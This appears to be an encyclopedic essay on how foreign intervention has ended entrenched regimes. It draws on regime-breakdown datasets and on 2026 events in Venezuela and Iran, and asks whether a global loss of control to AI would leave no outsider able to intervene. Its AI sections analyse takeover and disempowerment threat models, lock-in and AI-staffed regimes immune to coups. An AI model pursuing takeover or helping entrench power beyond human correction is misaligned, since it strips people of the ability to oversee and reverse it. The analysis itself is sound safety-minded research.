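# Outside intervention as a way of reversing entrenched power, and its absence in a global human–AI order

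## What outside intervention is, and why a global loss of control might leave none

Outside intervention is the use of force or pressure by foreign powers to change who rules a country. It has sometimes ended governments that their own people could not remove, as in the familiar case of Nazi Germany. Hitler came to power in 1933, and his police soon broke up most organised opposition. Communists, Social Democrats, churchmen, students and army officers kept resisting in scattered groups with no common command, and by one count the state executed 77,000 people. In the best-known attempt from inside, on 20 July 1944, a staff officer named Claus von Stauffenberg set off a bomb at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia. Hitler escaped with minor injuries, the coup collapsed within five hours, and the regime arrested about 7,000 people and executed 4,980. The regime lasted until May 1945, when Allied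 armies had overrun the country. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an analysis of whether advanced AI could make institutions last for millions of years, cites the "Thousand-Year Reich", which ended after 12 years because Germany lost a war, as an example of instability that comes from abroad.

The German plotters failed, but the regime still fell because the Allies had armies in Russia, Britain and America that the Gestapo could not reach. If people lost control to AI systems in every country at about the same time, the result could be a global human–AI order in which AI systems did most of the governing and producing and people could no longer change the arrangement. There might then be no place outside that order from which anyone could intervene.

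History supports this worry only in part. In *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*, Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018) catalogued more than 1,900 regimes between 1789 and 2016 and found that the most common endings were coups and changes steered by the rulers themselves. Foreign removal is one of several ways a regime can end. It matters most where power is entrenched, meaning that the people subject to it cannot remove it by ordinary means such as votes, courts, strikes and protest.

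### Removing a leader, ending a regime, returning power

A regime is the set of formal and informal rules that determine who can hold power, and it often outlives its leader. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, used that distinction to catalogue 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. When Islamic extremists assassinated the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat, Hosni Mubarak, a member of the same inner circle, replaced him and the rules stayed the same. The protests that drove out the Shah of Iran in 1979 ended a regime, but a clerical dictatorship followed. After Tunisia's dictator fled in 2011, members of the elite that had backed him helped move the country toward democracy. Only about 45 percent of leadership changes in autocracies brought a change of regime, and fewer than a quarter brought democracy.

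Foreign force can also remove a ruler but leave much of his government in power. On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid that took less than three hours. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. Reuters' *Maduro is out but his top allies still hold power in Venezuela* (2026) counted her among the "powerful cabal" at the top of the government. She still relied heavily on Maduro's security chiefs, according to *From Regime Change to Regime Management*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. She was still in office on 29 October, when she promised elections under a renewed electoral authority but gave no date, as MercoPress' *I am the right person* (2026) reported.

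Iran's case is starker. US and Israeli air strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him about a week later. The Islamic Republic was still in power in July, though *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) described it as under strain in its 47th year and Mojtaba's whereabouts as a mystery.

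Political scientists use the term "foreign-imposed regime change" for the removal of a country's rulers by another state, through invasion, covert action or the threat of force. The term fits Venezuela only loosely, because so far the leader has gone but much of the leadership group has stayed. Even when the whole regime falls, power may not return to the people it ruled. The defeat of 1945 destroyed the Nazi regime throughout Germany. West Germans elected a national parliament in 1949, but Germans in the Soviet zone came under a second dictatorship that lasted forty years. Geddes and her co-authors found, as a preliminary result, that dictatorships which end by force or in violence are less likely to give way to democracy, so an intervention may remove a ruler without doing much for the people who lived under that ruler.

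How much has to change before a regime counts as ended is partly a matter of judgement. Geddes and colleagues treat Iran's monarchy as a single regime from 1925 to 1979. Djuve and colleagues count it as ending with the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and again with the CIA-backed coup of 1953, because the coup replaced a government under an elected prime minister with the Shah's personal rule. Outsiders therefore helped end two Iranian regimes by the second account but none by the first, and the 1953 coup reduced Iranian self-government. The two datasets disagree throughout. For the years and countries that both cover, Geddes and colleagues record 280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic episodes, while Djuve and colleagues record 925 regimes.

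These choices affect the hazard rate, which is the chance that a regime still standing falls within the next year. If the rate is a steady 5 percent, about five of every hundred regimes standing in January will be gone by the next January. Geddes and her co-authors calculate that counting changes of leader as changes of regime makes autocracies look about half as durable as they are, while counting only transitions to democracy makes them look twice as durable. Anyone claiming that a ruler would be safer by some amount in a world without foreigners therefore needs to specify which kind of fall they mean.

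### What an outsider needs

An outside reverser is an actor that does not depend on a ruling power and that can and will force it to give up or return control. Four conditions have to hold for one to do its work:

- it has a base that the ruler does not control;
- it has enough means to prevail;
- it has a motive to use them;
- someone inside is able to take power back.

The war against Germany met these conditions slowly and at different times. In the summer of 1940, Britain had a base and every reason to want Hitler gone, but no prospect of landing an army that could reach Berlin. The Soviet Union and the United States brought the means when they entered the war in 1941, and victory took almost four more years.

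Outside powers need a motive to intervene, which is easy to overlook because the Allies' cause looks so obvious in retrospect. No foreign government invaded Germany between 1933 and 1939 to free the Germans. Britain and France went to war over Poland, the Soviet Union after Germany attacked it, and the United States after Germany declared war on it. The regime's aggression gave its enemies their reason to destroy it, and a ruler equally harsh at home but careful abroad might have lasted a good deal longer. Motives also affect what happens after the victory. The day before Rodríguez's address, MercoPress had reported Donald Trump's remarks that the United States was taking a lot of oil out of Venezuela for itself and that the country might become the 51st state. An intervener with aims like these can leave control with someone other than the country's people.

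Unless the last condition is met, an intervention replaces the ruler without returning power. The western Allies had people to hand over to. Konrad Adenauer, mayor of Cologne until the Nazis dismissed him in 1933, became West Germany's first chancellor in 1949, and millions of voters remembered how contested elections worked. Twelve years of dictatorship had not been long enough for that knowledge to disappear. After several generations, outsiders might win the war and find nobody to hand the country to. A leader's absence from the country can have a similar effect in the short run. The Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado got back in only in late October 2026, after seven failed attempts, when Rodríguez had been governing for more than nine months.

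### What people could lose to AI systems

Humans are disempowered when they can no longer steer the institutions and resources that determine their future. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, Bales (2024) divides disempowerment into three forms.

Domination is illegitimate power over people, where power means being able to get them to do what they otherwise would not. A good basketball coach has power over the players but does not dominate them, because they consent to it and benefit from it. Incapacitation is the loss of the capacity to build a decent life, which includes finding food and shelter, forming friendships and doing things that seem worth doing. Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence, as a species, over the decisions that shape civilisation. These forms can occur separately. Bales imagines people who are disenfranchised but not incapacitated, who keep most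 of the Earth's resources and live well on them while AI systems fill the rest of the galaxy with a civilisation of their own.

The three forms differ in whether they leave outsiders who could intervene. AI systems could dominate or incapacitate the people of one country while its neighbours stayed free, and those neighbours might then intervene, much as outsiders did in 1944. Complete disenfranchisement by definition covers the whole species, so it leaves no human outsiders. However, Bales treats disenfranchisement as a matter of degree, and partial forms might leave some people with enough influence to act.

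Terrible as it was, Nazi rule was not disenfranchisement in this sense, because human beings still made the decisions. The same would hold for a dictator who ruled the whole planet through obedient machines. Nearly everyone would have lost power, but the dictator's whims would still count as human influence over civilisation. Such a ruler would depend on aligned AI, meaning AI systems that reliably pursue the goals their makers or principals intended, whether or not those goals are good. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a regime which replaced its human supporters with systems aligned to its own goals would no longer have to fear a coup by those supporters. A government staffed in that way would have no officers like Stauffenberg to turn against it, so its subjects would need outside help even more.

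It is unclear how likely any of this is. Bales thinks the most radical forms of disempowerment would require very capable AI systems with goals that span long periods and large parts of the world, and he considers the existing arguments for expecting such systems speculative.

His paper is about takeover, in which AI systems seize power, but people could also lose control without anyone taking it from them. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they argue that disruption from AI systems far below superhuman ability could destroy it. This complicates the comparison with 1945. Armies can defeat a ruler, but if a society relies on systems that nobody can direct any longer, there may be no ruler to defeat, and a rescuer's task would be closer to repair.

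The same paper helps explain what being "able to take power back" involves. On its account, whoever is in control must be able to set goals and revise them when they fail. They also need a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, and a system whose parts work toward roughly the same goals. People who had left all of this to machines for decades might regain the formal right to govern without being able to use it.

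### One ruler everywhere, or many

A loss of control that reached every country could take two shapes, and the outsider would be missing for a different reason in each.

In a unified order, one power rules the world and has no independent rival. That power would probably be what *AGI and Lock-in* calls a dominant institution, a body with uncontested military and economic superiority over everyone else. A rescue would have no base to start from, because no territory, industry or army would be beyond the ruler's reach. According to the same paper, foreign intervention would no longer be relevant in a highly unified world.

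In a uniform order, many separate powers remain, but people have lost control in all of them. This could happen gradually, without a seizure of power anywhere. There would be plenty of bases and means for intervention, and the powers might well fight one another. But a state that no longer answers to its own population has no evident reason to restore another population's control, and if it invaded a neighbour, the likely result would be a new ruler. There might also be no people able to take control back.

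Either order raises the possibility of lock-in, in which some feature of society becomes very likely to last for an extremely long time. The hazard rate, or yearly chance that the order falls, drops close to zero and stays there. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that if society has some fixed chance each year of settling into a state it will not leave, it will almost certainly do so given enough years. The argument does not predict which state that will be, and the yearly chance might change over time. So far, every regime that became entrenched in one country has had other countries around it.

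As of December 2026, outside intervention is still possible, because several states and companies hold strong AI systems and no global AI-run order exists. Chin and colleagues list safety policies from Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI and South Korea's Naver that address loss of control. The events in Caracas and Tehran earlier in the year showed that governments are still able and willing to use force against one another's rulers.

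## How often regimes and empires have fallen to outsiders

Foreign states ended about 4% of the autocracies that fell between 1946 and 2010. Since the French Revolution, they have ended roughly 10% to 33% of all regimes that fell, and much of that share comes from a few great wars. These figures come from two datasets that use different definitions of a regime, and their makers often had to choose a single cause for an event that had several.

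### Autocracies since 1946

Of the 280 autocratic regimes that Geddes and colleagues identified, 223 had fallen by the end of 2010 and 57 were still in power. Coders chose how each regime fell from a fixed list, which lists foreign imposition or invasion separately from coups, uprisings and civil wars. *Regime Failure*, a codebook entry from the Quality of Government Institute, reproduces the list. The table below combines counts from *all_gwf_periods*, a guide to the dataset for users of statistical software, with percentages from *How Dictatorships Work* by Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018).

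| How the regime ended | Number | Share of endings |
|---|---|---|
| Military coup | 77 | 35% |
| Election won by someone the regime did not back | 59 | 26% |
| Popular uprising | 38 | 17% |
| Insurgency or civil war | 17 | 8% |
| Insiders changed the rules | about 18 | 8% |
| Foreign imposition or invasion | about 9 | 4% |
| State dissolved or lost control of its territory | about 5 | 2% |

The last three numbers are estimates from the percentages. Those three rows total only 32 regimes, so foreign force ended at most 14 percent. The bottom row may include a few conquests, because it covers states that another state absorbed.

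Geddes and colleagues explain that coups are the most common route because they need so few people. A handful of officers can carry one out in a day or two, since soldiers usually obey orders. An insurgency has to arm and feed its fighters, sometimes for years, and defeating a ruler in an election takes the cooperation of roughly half the adult population. About half of coup attempts still fail. Coup attempts run at 9.6 percent a year in dictatorships that let opposition parties compete and 14.0 percent in those that do not, which fits the idea that opponents look for the easiest route open to them. Foreign invasion is seldom among their options, because another country's government makes that decision.

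Most of these endings were far less violent than the fall of Berlin in 1945. Nobody died in 125 of the 223, and more than a thousand people died in only 28.

### Two centuries of regimes

The Historical Regime Data of Djuve and colleagues go back to 1789 and cover 197 polities, including colonies and semi-autonomous territories as well as sovereign states. Djuve did most of the coding over about two years, using national histories, research articles and encyclopedias. When coders doubted whether one regime had replaced another, they wrote up both versions, and her two co-authors decided between them. For every ending, the coders chose the most important process from 14 categories and could list other contributing processes in a second variable. One category is for regimes that still exist. Of the other 13, two cover regimes ended directly by outsiders, through defeat in an interstate war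 or through any other kind of foreign intervention.

Djuve and her co-authors chart how common each mode was but don't print the percentages. The most common mode was change that the rulers themselves steered without liberalising, such as turning a monarchy into a republic or handing a colony over to self-rule. Military coups were almost as common, and coups rank first if palace coups and other civilian coups are included. Guided liberalisation was third, lost interstate wars fourth and other foreign intervention fifth, ahead of popular uprisings and civil wars. Foreign intervention has therefore ended more regimes since 1789 than popular uprisings have, even without counting lost wars, although the postwar table gives the opposite impression.

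The ranking also allows a rough estimate of the share of regime endings caused by outsiders. About 170 regimes were still standing when the data stop in 2016, roughly a tenth of the number that had fallen. Lost wars ended more regimes than that, and foreign intervention ended fewer. Three other modes were each more common than lost wars, so lost wars account for at most a quarter of the endings. Together, lost wars and foreign intervention make up more than a tenth of all endings and less than a third.

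Djuve and colleagues also print full timelines for five countries, which they chose as examples and not as a sample.

| Country | Regime endings | Lost interstate war | Other foreign intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbia | 17 | 5 | 2 |
| France | 12 | 4 | 0 |
| China | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Mexico | about 40 | 1 | 1 |
| Russia | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Outsiders caused 17 of the about 95 endings counted here, or 18 percent, but the variation between countries matters more than the average. Serbia lay in the path of several empires, while no foreign power ended a regime in Russia, at least by this coding.

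The four French cases are Napoleon's empire, Napoleon III's in 1870, the Third Republic in 1940 and the Vichy government in 1944. Only the last resembles a rescue, and even then the Allies were partly reversing what another outsider had done, since the German army they drove out had destroyed a democracy four years earlier. A count of regimes that fell to foreigners therefore includes both liberations and conquests, and for much of the period foreign armies more often came to conquer.

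The share also varied widely over time. Endings through interstate war peaked around the French Revolutionary and Napoleonic wars and again in the middle of the twentieth century, with smaller peaks in the 1860s and 1870s and after the First World War. Between 1880 and 1914, only 1 to 5 percent of regimes fell in any year, from any cause. The figure rose to nearly 20 percent in the years just after each world war. It had reached about 20 percent once before, in 1848, when revolutions spread from country to country and foreign armies did little to start them.

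This timing explains much of the gap between the two datasets. Geddes and her co-authors begin in 1946, the year after the end of the Second World War, which had brought down governments across Europe and Asia. They also count only the fall of autocracies in independent countries, so their 223 endings would not include the conquest of a democracy or the seizure of a colony from another empire. Their 4 percent covers dictatorships in a period when the great powers avoided fighting one another directly, while the larger share covers all kinds of regime in a period that included two world wars.

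### When several causes work together

The two datasets differ on Iran because they use different criteria for what makes a regime. Geddes and colleagues count one monarchy throughout because the shah, first the father and then the son, made the basic decisions with a small circle of advisers he chose himself. Djuve and colleagues count breaks in 1941 and 1953. They also treat the ten weeks between the shah's flight in January 1979 and the declaration of the Islamic Republic in April as a separate regime, because a regency council was trying to govern. Their count is therefore four regime endings by 1979 instead of one.

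The shorter list suits a question about who belonged to the ruling group, and the longer one suits a question about how much say Iranians had in their government. The longer list seems better for studying entrenched power, because Iranians lost influence over their government in 1953 even though the dynasty continued.

Scholars who agree that a regime ended may still disagree about the cause. The CIA backed the 1953 coup in Iran, but Iranian officers and politicians took part in it. A coder who can name only one process has to choose between a coup and foreign intervention, and either choice leaves out some of those responsible. Montenegro posed the same problem in 1918. Allied and Serbian troops were occupying the country when an assembly in Podgorica voted to join the new kingdom of Serbs, Croats and Slovenes. Djuve and colleagues record this as a change that Montenegro's own leaders directed,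 and they note foreign intervention only in the variable that allows several causes.

The coding sometimes understates the role of outsiders and sometimes overstates it. All the Russian endings in the table above are coded as domestic, including those of 1917. Yet the tsar fell in the third year of a losing war with Germany, and it is hard to believe that the Petrograd garrison would have mutinied as it did without that war. The coders attribute the end of Napoleon III's empire in 1870 to war, and Prussian troops had indeed captured him at Sedan. But a crowd of Parisians and a group of republican deputies proclaimed the new republic two days later, and Prussia had not gone to war to change France's constitution.

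A check by a second researcher gives some idea of how uncertain the coding is. The researcher recoded six Latin American countries, most of them chosen because they looked difficult. Of the 52 regimes on the original list, the second coder matched both the end date and the cause for 39, and only the date for another five. So when the two coders agreed on the date, they disagreed on the cause about one time in nine. Cases in the world wars are probably easier to code than these, and cases involving covert action are probably harder.

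Counting every regime equally also gives more weight to countries whose governments changed often. Haiti went through twelve coups before the United States occupied it in 1915. Those coups count as twelve domestic endings and the occupation as one, although the occupation lasted nineteen years and some of the governments before it lasted months. Bolivia has 45 regimes in the data, compared with Sweden's 7. The high share of coups therefore owes a lot to governments that were never entrenched, and it is a poor guide to what removes a ruler who has survived for thirty years.

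A list of endings also leaves out the regimes that outsiders kept in power. Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956, and in the postwar dataset Hungary's communist regime runs without a break from 1947 to 1990. If the regime had fallen in 1956, it would have counted as one more ended by a popular uprising. Foreign powers have thus affected how often insiders overthrow regimes, as well as how often outsiders do.

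### Empires and the deaths of states

Records of empires cover a longer period but contain less information about why they ended. In *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), Samuel Arbesman examined 41 ancient empires and found that their lifetimes fit an exponential distribution with a mean of about 220 years. Under that distribution, half of empires end within about 150 years, and the risk of ending is the same at every age, a little under half a percent a year. On this evidence, an empire that had lasted three centuries was as likely to end in the next year as one that had lasted thirty years.

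In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Marten Scheffer and colleagues report instead, from a larger set of several hundred premodern states, that a state's risk of ending rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. They suggest that states may lose resilience as they age, through environmental damage, growing inequality or institutions that take too much from the population.

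The two findings may conflict less than they appear to. Forty-one cases are too few to rule out a moderate rise in risk with age. And if some empires were much frailer than others, the frail ones would have fallen early and left a sturdier group behind, which could hide the ageing of each individual empire. However, neither study can separate internal from external causes, because both work from the dates when empires began and ended. Strong neighbours appearing at random would produce a constant hazard, but so would incompetent heirs appearing at random. Evidence of ageing is also ambiguous, because a state might decay from within for two hundred years and still fall only when invaded. In that case, decay alone would not end a state that had no neighbours. All of the empires in these lists had neighbours of some kind.

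Empires also differ from regimes. Rome had dozens of violent successions but counts as one empire in such a list. The low hazard rate of ancient empires is therefore not evidence that ancient emperors were secure.

The cause is usually clearer when a foreign power takes over an entire country. In *State Death* (2007), Tanisha Fazal studied such cases since 1816, counting a state as dead when it formally lost control of its foreign policy to another state. Many states died in the nineteenth century and the first half of the twentieth, most of them violently, and buffer states between two rivals were at greatest risk. Violent state death almost stopped after 1945. Fazal attributes much of the change to a norm against conquest, which the United States did much to uphold.

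The list of polities in the Historical Regime Data shows a similar pattern. About twenty German and Italian states drop out of it, nearly all between 1861 and 1871, as Prussia and Piedmont built national states. Hanover, Nassau and Hesse-Kassel all disappeared in 1866. Only three polities disappear after 1945. South Vietnam was conquered in 1975, and East Germany and South Yemen each united with a neighbour in 1990. Kuwait is not among them because its annexation was so brief. Iraq annexed it in August 1990, and about seven months later an American-led coalition restored the country and returned power to its unelected emir.

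Outside interference continued as conquest declined. Fazal argues that powerful states that could no longer annex a country turned more often to replacing its leaders. This change has some advantages for people under an entrenched ruler, because an outsider who does not intend to stay could at least hand the country back, though what tends to happen after a foreign removal is a separate question.

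### How much the outside risk adds

The postwar data allow a simple calculation of what a dictator would gain if every foreign army disappeared. Geddes and colleagues have 4,587 yearly observations of autocracies, and 223 endings in that many years come to a hazard rate of about 4.9 percent. The nine or so endings by foreign force contribute 0.2 percentage points of this. If inside and outside risks are constant and independent, they simply add up, and a regime's expected lifetime is one divided by their sum:

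expected lifetime = 1 / (inside risk + outside risk)

The average autocracy's expected lifespan is 20.6 years with both risks and 21.4 years without the risk of foreign force. Attributing all 32 uncertain cases in the table to outsiders raises the second figure to only 24 years.

The same formula gives a very different result for a regime with little to fear at home. If the inside risk has fallen to 0.2 percent a year and the outside risk is also 0.2 percent, the regime's expected lifetime is 250 years, and removing the outside risk doubles it to 500. As the inside risk approaches zero, the outside risk becomes nearly the only limit on the regime's life. These figures are illustrations, since real risks change from decade to decade and affect one another. For example, a neighbour that shelters exiles or arms a rebel group raises the inside risk even if it never attacks.

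Some evidence suggests that foreign force does topple regimes of this kind. *Military Rule* (2014), a review article on dictatorships led by soldiers, compares military strongmen, who rule alone, with juntas, in which officers can restrain their leader. Insurgency, popular uprising or invasion removed strongmen more often than juntas or civilian dictators. One reason may be that strongmen fear what follows. In the data of Geddes and colleagues, 69 percent of leaders with highly personal power faced exile, prison or death after losing office, against 37 percent of those who led through a dominant party. A ruler with that prospect has little reason to negotiate, so removing him tends to take force. But the comparison groups invasion with two kinds of domestic revolt, so it does not show how much of the difference is due to foreigners.

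Djuve and colleagues also tested which conditions preceded each kind of regime ending. Coups and guided changes were most likely in regimes partway between autocracy and democracy, and uprisings were most likely in poor countries. Neither pattern held for regimes that fell through interstate war. If anything, the most autocratic regimes were the likeliest to end that way, though they tended not to end through coups or guided changes. The war estimates rest on fewer than a fifth as many observations as those for coups, so better data could easily change this last result. Still, it is what one would expect if the causes of these wars have little to do with discontent at home.

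By contrast, four of the longest-lived autocracies in the postwar data did not finally fall to a foreign army. They were Ethiopia's monarchy (1889–1974), Mexico's revolutionary regime (1915–2000), white rule in South Africa (1910–1994) and the Soviet regime (1917–1991). Italy conquered Ethiopia in 1936, but British-led forces restored the emperor in 1941, and his own officers deposed him in 1974. Mexico's ruling party lost an election. South Africa's government negotiated an end to white rule under pressure from abroad and from the black majority. The Soviet Union broke apart after its own leaders loosened their control.

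Even after long rule, each of these countries still had people who could act against the regime. Ethiopia had an army that could turn on the emperor, Mexico had voters and rival parties, and South Africa had a mass movement and an economy that depended on black labour. The leaders of the Soviet republics had governments of their own to take over. The argument that an outsider is needed is strongest where a ruler doesn't depend on any such people, but neither dataset contains a regime that had no need of them at all.

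## Invasion and the forced removal of rulers

Foreign armies have often driven out rulers, but they have seldom left behind a government that its own people control. To do both, they have to defeat or bypass the security forces, remove the leadership, hold the territory while a new government forms, and hand power to it. Many of the best-known failures began with a quick military victory.

### Where an intervention can fail

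Security forces defeat some attempts to remove a ruler. In 1961 a force of Cuban exiles organised by the CIA landed at the Bay of Pigs. Fidel Castro's government had known for months about the training camps in Florida and Guatemala, so his army was waiting. Field (2026), in *Trump wants regime change in Iran*, compares this with Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when the United States feared a rout and offered to evacuate President Zelensky, but the Russian advance stalled. In both cases the power behind the attack was far larger than the country being attacked.

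Aircraft and missiles can bypass an army, but they cannot take over ministries or police a city. In *After the strike*, O'Hanlon and Talmadge (2026) reviewed recent air campaigns and found that where rulers fell, local fighters did much of the work on the ground. These were the Northern Alliance in Afghanistan in 2001, helped by American special forces and CIA officers, and the rebels who killed Muammar Gaddafi in Libya in 2011. Even in Kosovo in 1999, where NATO wanted only to protect the Albanian population, the campaign took about ten times as many aircraft and about ten times as long as NATO had forecast.

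Leaders can also escape an invading force. The United States tried to kill Saddam Hussein on the opening night of the 2003 war but failed, and did not find him until December.

Holding territory is harder if the defeated army scatters. Soldiers go home or into the countryside with their weapons, and some become the core of an insurgency. Alexander Downes, a political scientist at George Washington University, calls this military disintegration. His other explanation for failure is what he calls the problem of competing principals. A leader installed by foreigners has to satisfy both the foreign patron and the population, who usually want different things. Pleasing the patron invites a revolt or a coup, but a leader who pleases the population may lose the patron's support. According to a review of his work, Responsible Statecraft's *No way around it, all regime change policies are bound to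 crash* (2021), Downes thinks neither more resources nor better planning can fully avoid these problems.

### Cambodia, Uganda and Iraq

After repeated Khmer Rouge raids on Vietnamese villages, Vietnam invaded Cambodia on 25 December 1978 with about 150,000 troops and took Phnom Penh on 7 January 1979. In less than four years the Khmer Rouge had caused the deaths of perhaps 1.5 to 2 million people, and they had crushed the one serious revolt against them, in the country's east. The invasion ended the mass killing, but Pol Pot and much of his army reached the Thai border, where China supplied them, and they fought on for most of two decades.

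Vietnam chose the new government from Cambodians who had defected from the Khmer Rouge, and its army stayed until 1989. The UN ran an election in 1993, and the party of Hun Sen, one of those defectors, came second. He still forced his way into a shared premiership, ousted his co-premier in 1997 and governed until 2023, when his son took over. Cambodians were far safer than under Pol Pot but had hardly any more power to dismiss their rulers.

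Tanzania also overthrew a ruler who had attacked it first. Idi Amin's Ugandan troops seized a strip of Tanzanian territory in October 1978. President Julius Nyerere's army drove them out, then advanced into Uganda with Ugandan exiles and took Kampala in April 1979. Amin fled to Libya.

Just before Kampala fell, the exiles had agreed at a conference in Tanzania on a civilian president, Yusuf Lule, who lasted 68 days. A military commission removed his successor in less than a year, and Milton Obote, whom Amin had overthrown in 1971 and Nyerere had sheltered since, returned to office through a disputed election. Amin's former soldiers were already raiding the north-west from across the border, much as one would expect from Downes's account of scattered armies. Yoweri Museveni, who had fought beside the Tanzanians, began a rebellion against Obote, took Kampala in 1986 and was still president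 forty years later. Tanzania had sent most of its troops home by 1981, and its short stay did not solve the problem of the successor any better than Vietnam's long one.

The American-led force that invaded Iraq in March 2003 took Baghdad within three weeks. The occupation authority under Paul Bremer then dissolved the ruling Ba'ath Party, purged senior officials from every ministry, including those who ran schools and hospitals, and disbanded the army without disarming it. Rajan (2026), in *Killing the Leader, Not the Regime*, blames these decisions for leaving hundreds of thousands of armed men unemployed and resentful. The groups best prepared to take over were Shia parties and militias that Iran had cultivated in exile since the 1980s. Downes argues that the Iraqi army had already fallen apart before Bremer's decree, and that the decree made a bad situation worse. Rajan's account suggests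 that a more careful occupier might have avoided much of the violence, while Downes's suggests that the invasion itself had already done much of the damage.

Unlike Cambodians and Ugandans in the first year or two after their liberation, Iraqis got contested elections that settled who governed. But in a 2013 policy brief, *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, Downes and Monten put the toll at about 4,500 American military deaths and, on conservative estimates, more than 100,000 Iraqi civilian deaths. They noted that Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, scored Iraq as barely more democratic after ten years than before the invasion.

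### What happens after imposed regime changes

Three cases cannot show what usually happens, and the best-known ones may be unusual. *Forced to Be Free?* (Monten and Downes 2013), the main study of democracy after forced removal, examined seventy cases from the twentieth century. It includes removals that left the rest of a government in place, but excludes annexations because it counts only cases in which the state remained formally sovereign afterwards.

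The study matched countries that had experienced an imposed change with similar countries that had not. A before-and-after comparison would mislead, because interveners do not choose countries at random. If they tend to invade poor and divided countries, democracy might fail there with or without an invasion. On average, countries with an imposed change made little democratic progress relative to their matches and were no more likely to become stable democracies. Democratic interveners did no better than authoritarian ones, and the United States did no better than other democracies.

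Interventions that removed a leader but left the political institutions in place were the least likely to bring democracy. Interveners did better when they built new institutions, for instance by sponsoring elections, but only where the country was already fairly rich, had few ethnic or social divisions, or had been democratic before. Downes and Monten point out that the weak, poor states whose governments are easiest to overthrow are also the least likely to become democracies afterwards.

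It is debatable how firmly the data support this. Peceny's (2014) review of the study, *Article Review 26*, notes that efforts to build democratic institutions are strongly and positively associated with democracy across all 6,618 observations. Among the matched cases, the association is significant only at the 10 percent level, meaning that chance alone would produce one that strong up to a tenth of the time. Peceny accepts that the matched result deserves more weight, but he thinks it might change with a different list of cases. The study excludes interventions to settle civil wars, such as the one in Bosnia, and American pressure on allies such as El Salvador, some of which ended in elected governments. It also excludes failed attempts, such as American support for the UNITA rebels in Angola. Including both the successes and the failures might barely change the average.

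Imposed regime change often leads to civil war. Downes reports in *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, an essay excerpted on the history site Bunk, that more than 40 percent of states that undergo it have a civil war within ten years. Sometimes the change itself involves killing. After a Romanian invasion unseated Hungary's communist government in 1919, the new ruler, Miklós Horthy, carried out a "White Terror" that killed about 5,000 people.

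Some of these countries were heading for war anyway, so the 40 percent figure does not show how many of the wars the interventions caused. *Catastrophic Success* (Downes, 2023) addresses this problem with a statistical analysis of about 120 imposed changes between 1816 and 2008. It finds that they raise the likelihood of civil war and of the violent removal of later leaders, and that they do not make conflict between the intervener and the target less likely. Changes that replace only the leader are the most common kind and the most likely to end badly. James Lee Ray, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, accepts much of this but criticises the choice of control variables. For example, if an invasion wrecks an economy and this leads to civil war, an analysis that holds the economy constant will miss part of the invasion's effect. Better controls could make the estimated effect larger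 or smaller.

These lists include only interventions that removed a leader, so they cannot show how often attempts succeed. For covert action, Lindsey O'Rourke, a political scientist at Boston College, counted failures as well as successes. Her book *Covert Regime Change* covers 64 covert American attempts at regime change between 1947 and 1989. In a passage that the Mises Institute quotes, she reports that 39 of them, or 61 percent, failed to replace their targets. Most also did not stay secret, so the United States was often left with the same government and a worse relationship with it.

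The 25 operations that worked in this narrow sense put American-backed forces in power, which is very different from returning power to the population. The US-backed coup in Chile in 1973 brought Augusto Pinochet to power, and he ruled as a dictator, as the Shah had in Iran after 1953. Carlos Castillo Armas, whom the CIA helped to power in Guatemala in 1954, was assassinated three years later. A secret operation avoids an invasion, but it leaves the intervener without an army in the country to protect an election or stop the new ruler from cancelling one.

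### Venezuela and Iran in 2026

In January 2026, American forces got past Venezuela's defences, captured Nicolás Maduro and left, without the usual step of holding territory. According to Rajan, Delcy Rodríguez, who succeeded Maduro, had coordinated with American officials beforehand and offered to serve in a transitional government and work with American oil companies.

Runrun.es' *A seis meses de la extracción* (2026) counted more than 50 appointments of ministers, deputy ministers and other officials in Rodríguez's first six months. By July the government was no longer quite the one Maduro had left, though Rodríguez had made the appointments herself. MercoPress' *Six months after Maduro's capture, Rodríguez's interim mandate expires after the quake* (2026) reported that there was no clear plan for what would follow her 180-day interim mandate, which was due to expire on 3 July, nine days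 after earthquakes that killed more than 2,500 people. She stayed in office. In September, Rey Maté's *Sin elecciones a la vista* (2026) described Washington as holding that Venezuela was not yet ready for a democratic vote, and in November Rodríguez told *The New Yorker* that she had never wanted to stand in elections.

Rodríguez was still interim president on 7 December, when Gestión's *Delcy Rodríguez sobre captura de Maduro* (2026) reported that she had called the day of the raid the beginning of a transformation. Her government had earlier called the raid an act of aggression. The raid removed Maduro and changed Venezuela's policy toward the United States, but it did not give Venezuelans the power to choose who governs them. If the informal rules that decide who holds office now include Washington's approval, the regime has arguably changed, but in that case control has moved from a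 small group in Caracas to a foreign government.

The declared aim against Iran was more ambitious. *An Unlearned Lesson* (Jackson, 2026) recounts that on 28 February Donald Trump told Iranians to "take over your government" once the strikes were over, and that Benjamin Netanyahu said much the same. The strikes that killed Ali Khamenei that day also killed the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, the defence minister and dozens of other senior figures. No ground force followed. The Iranians most likely to answer Trump's call had joined nationwide protests only weeks earlier, and the government had killed thousands of people while suppressing those protests. O'Hanlon and Talmadge warned within days of the strikes that the Libyan rebels of 2011 had been much stronger than any opposition inside Iran.

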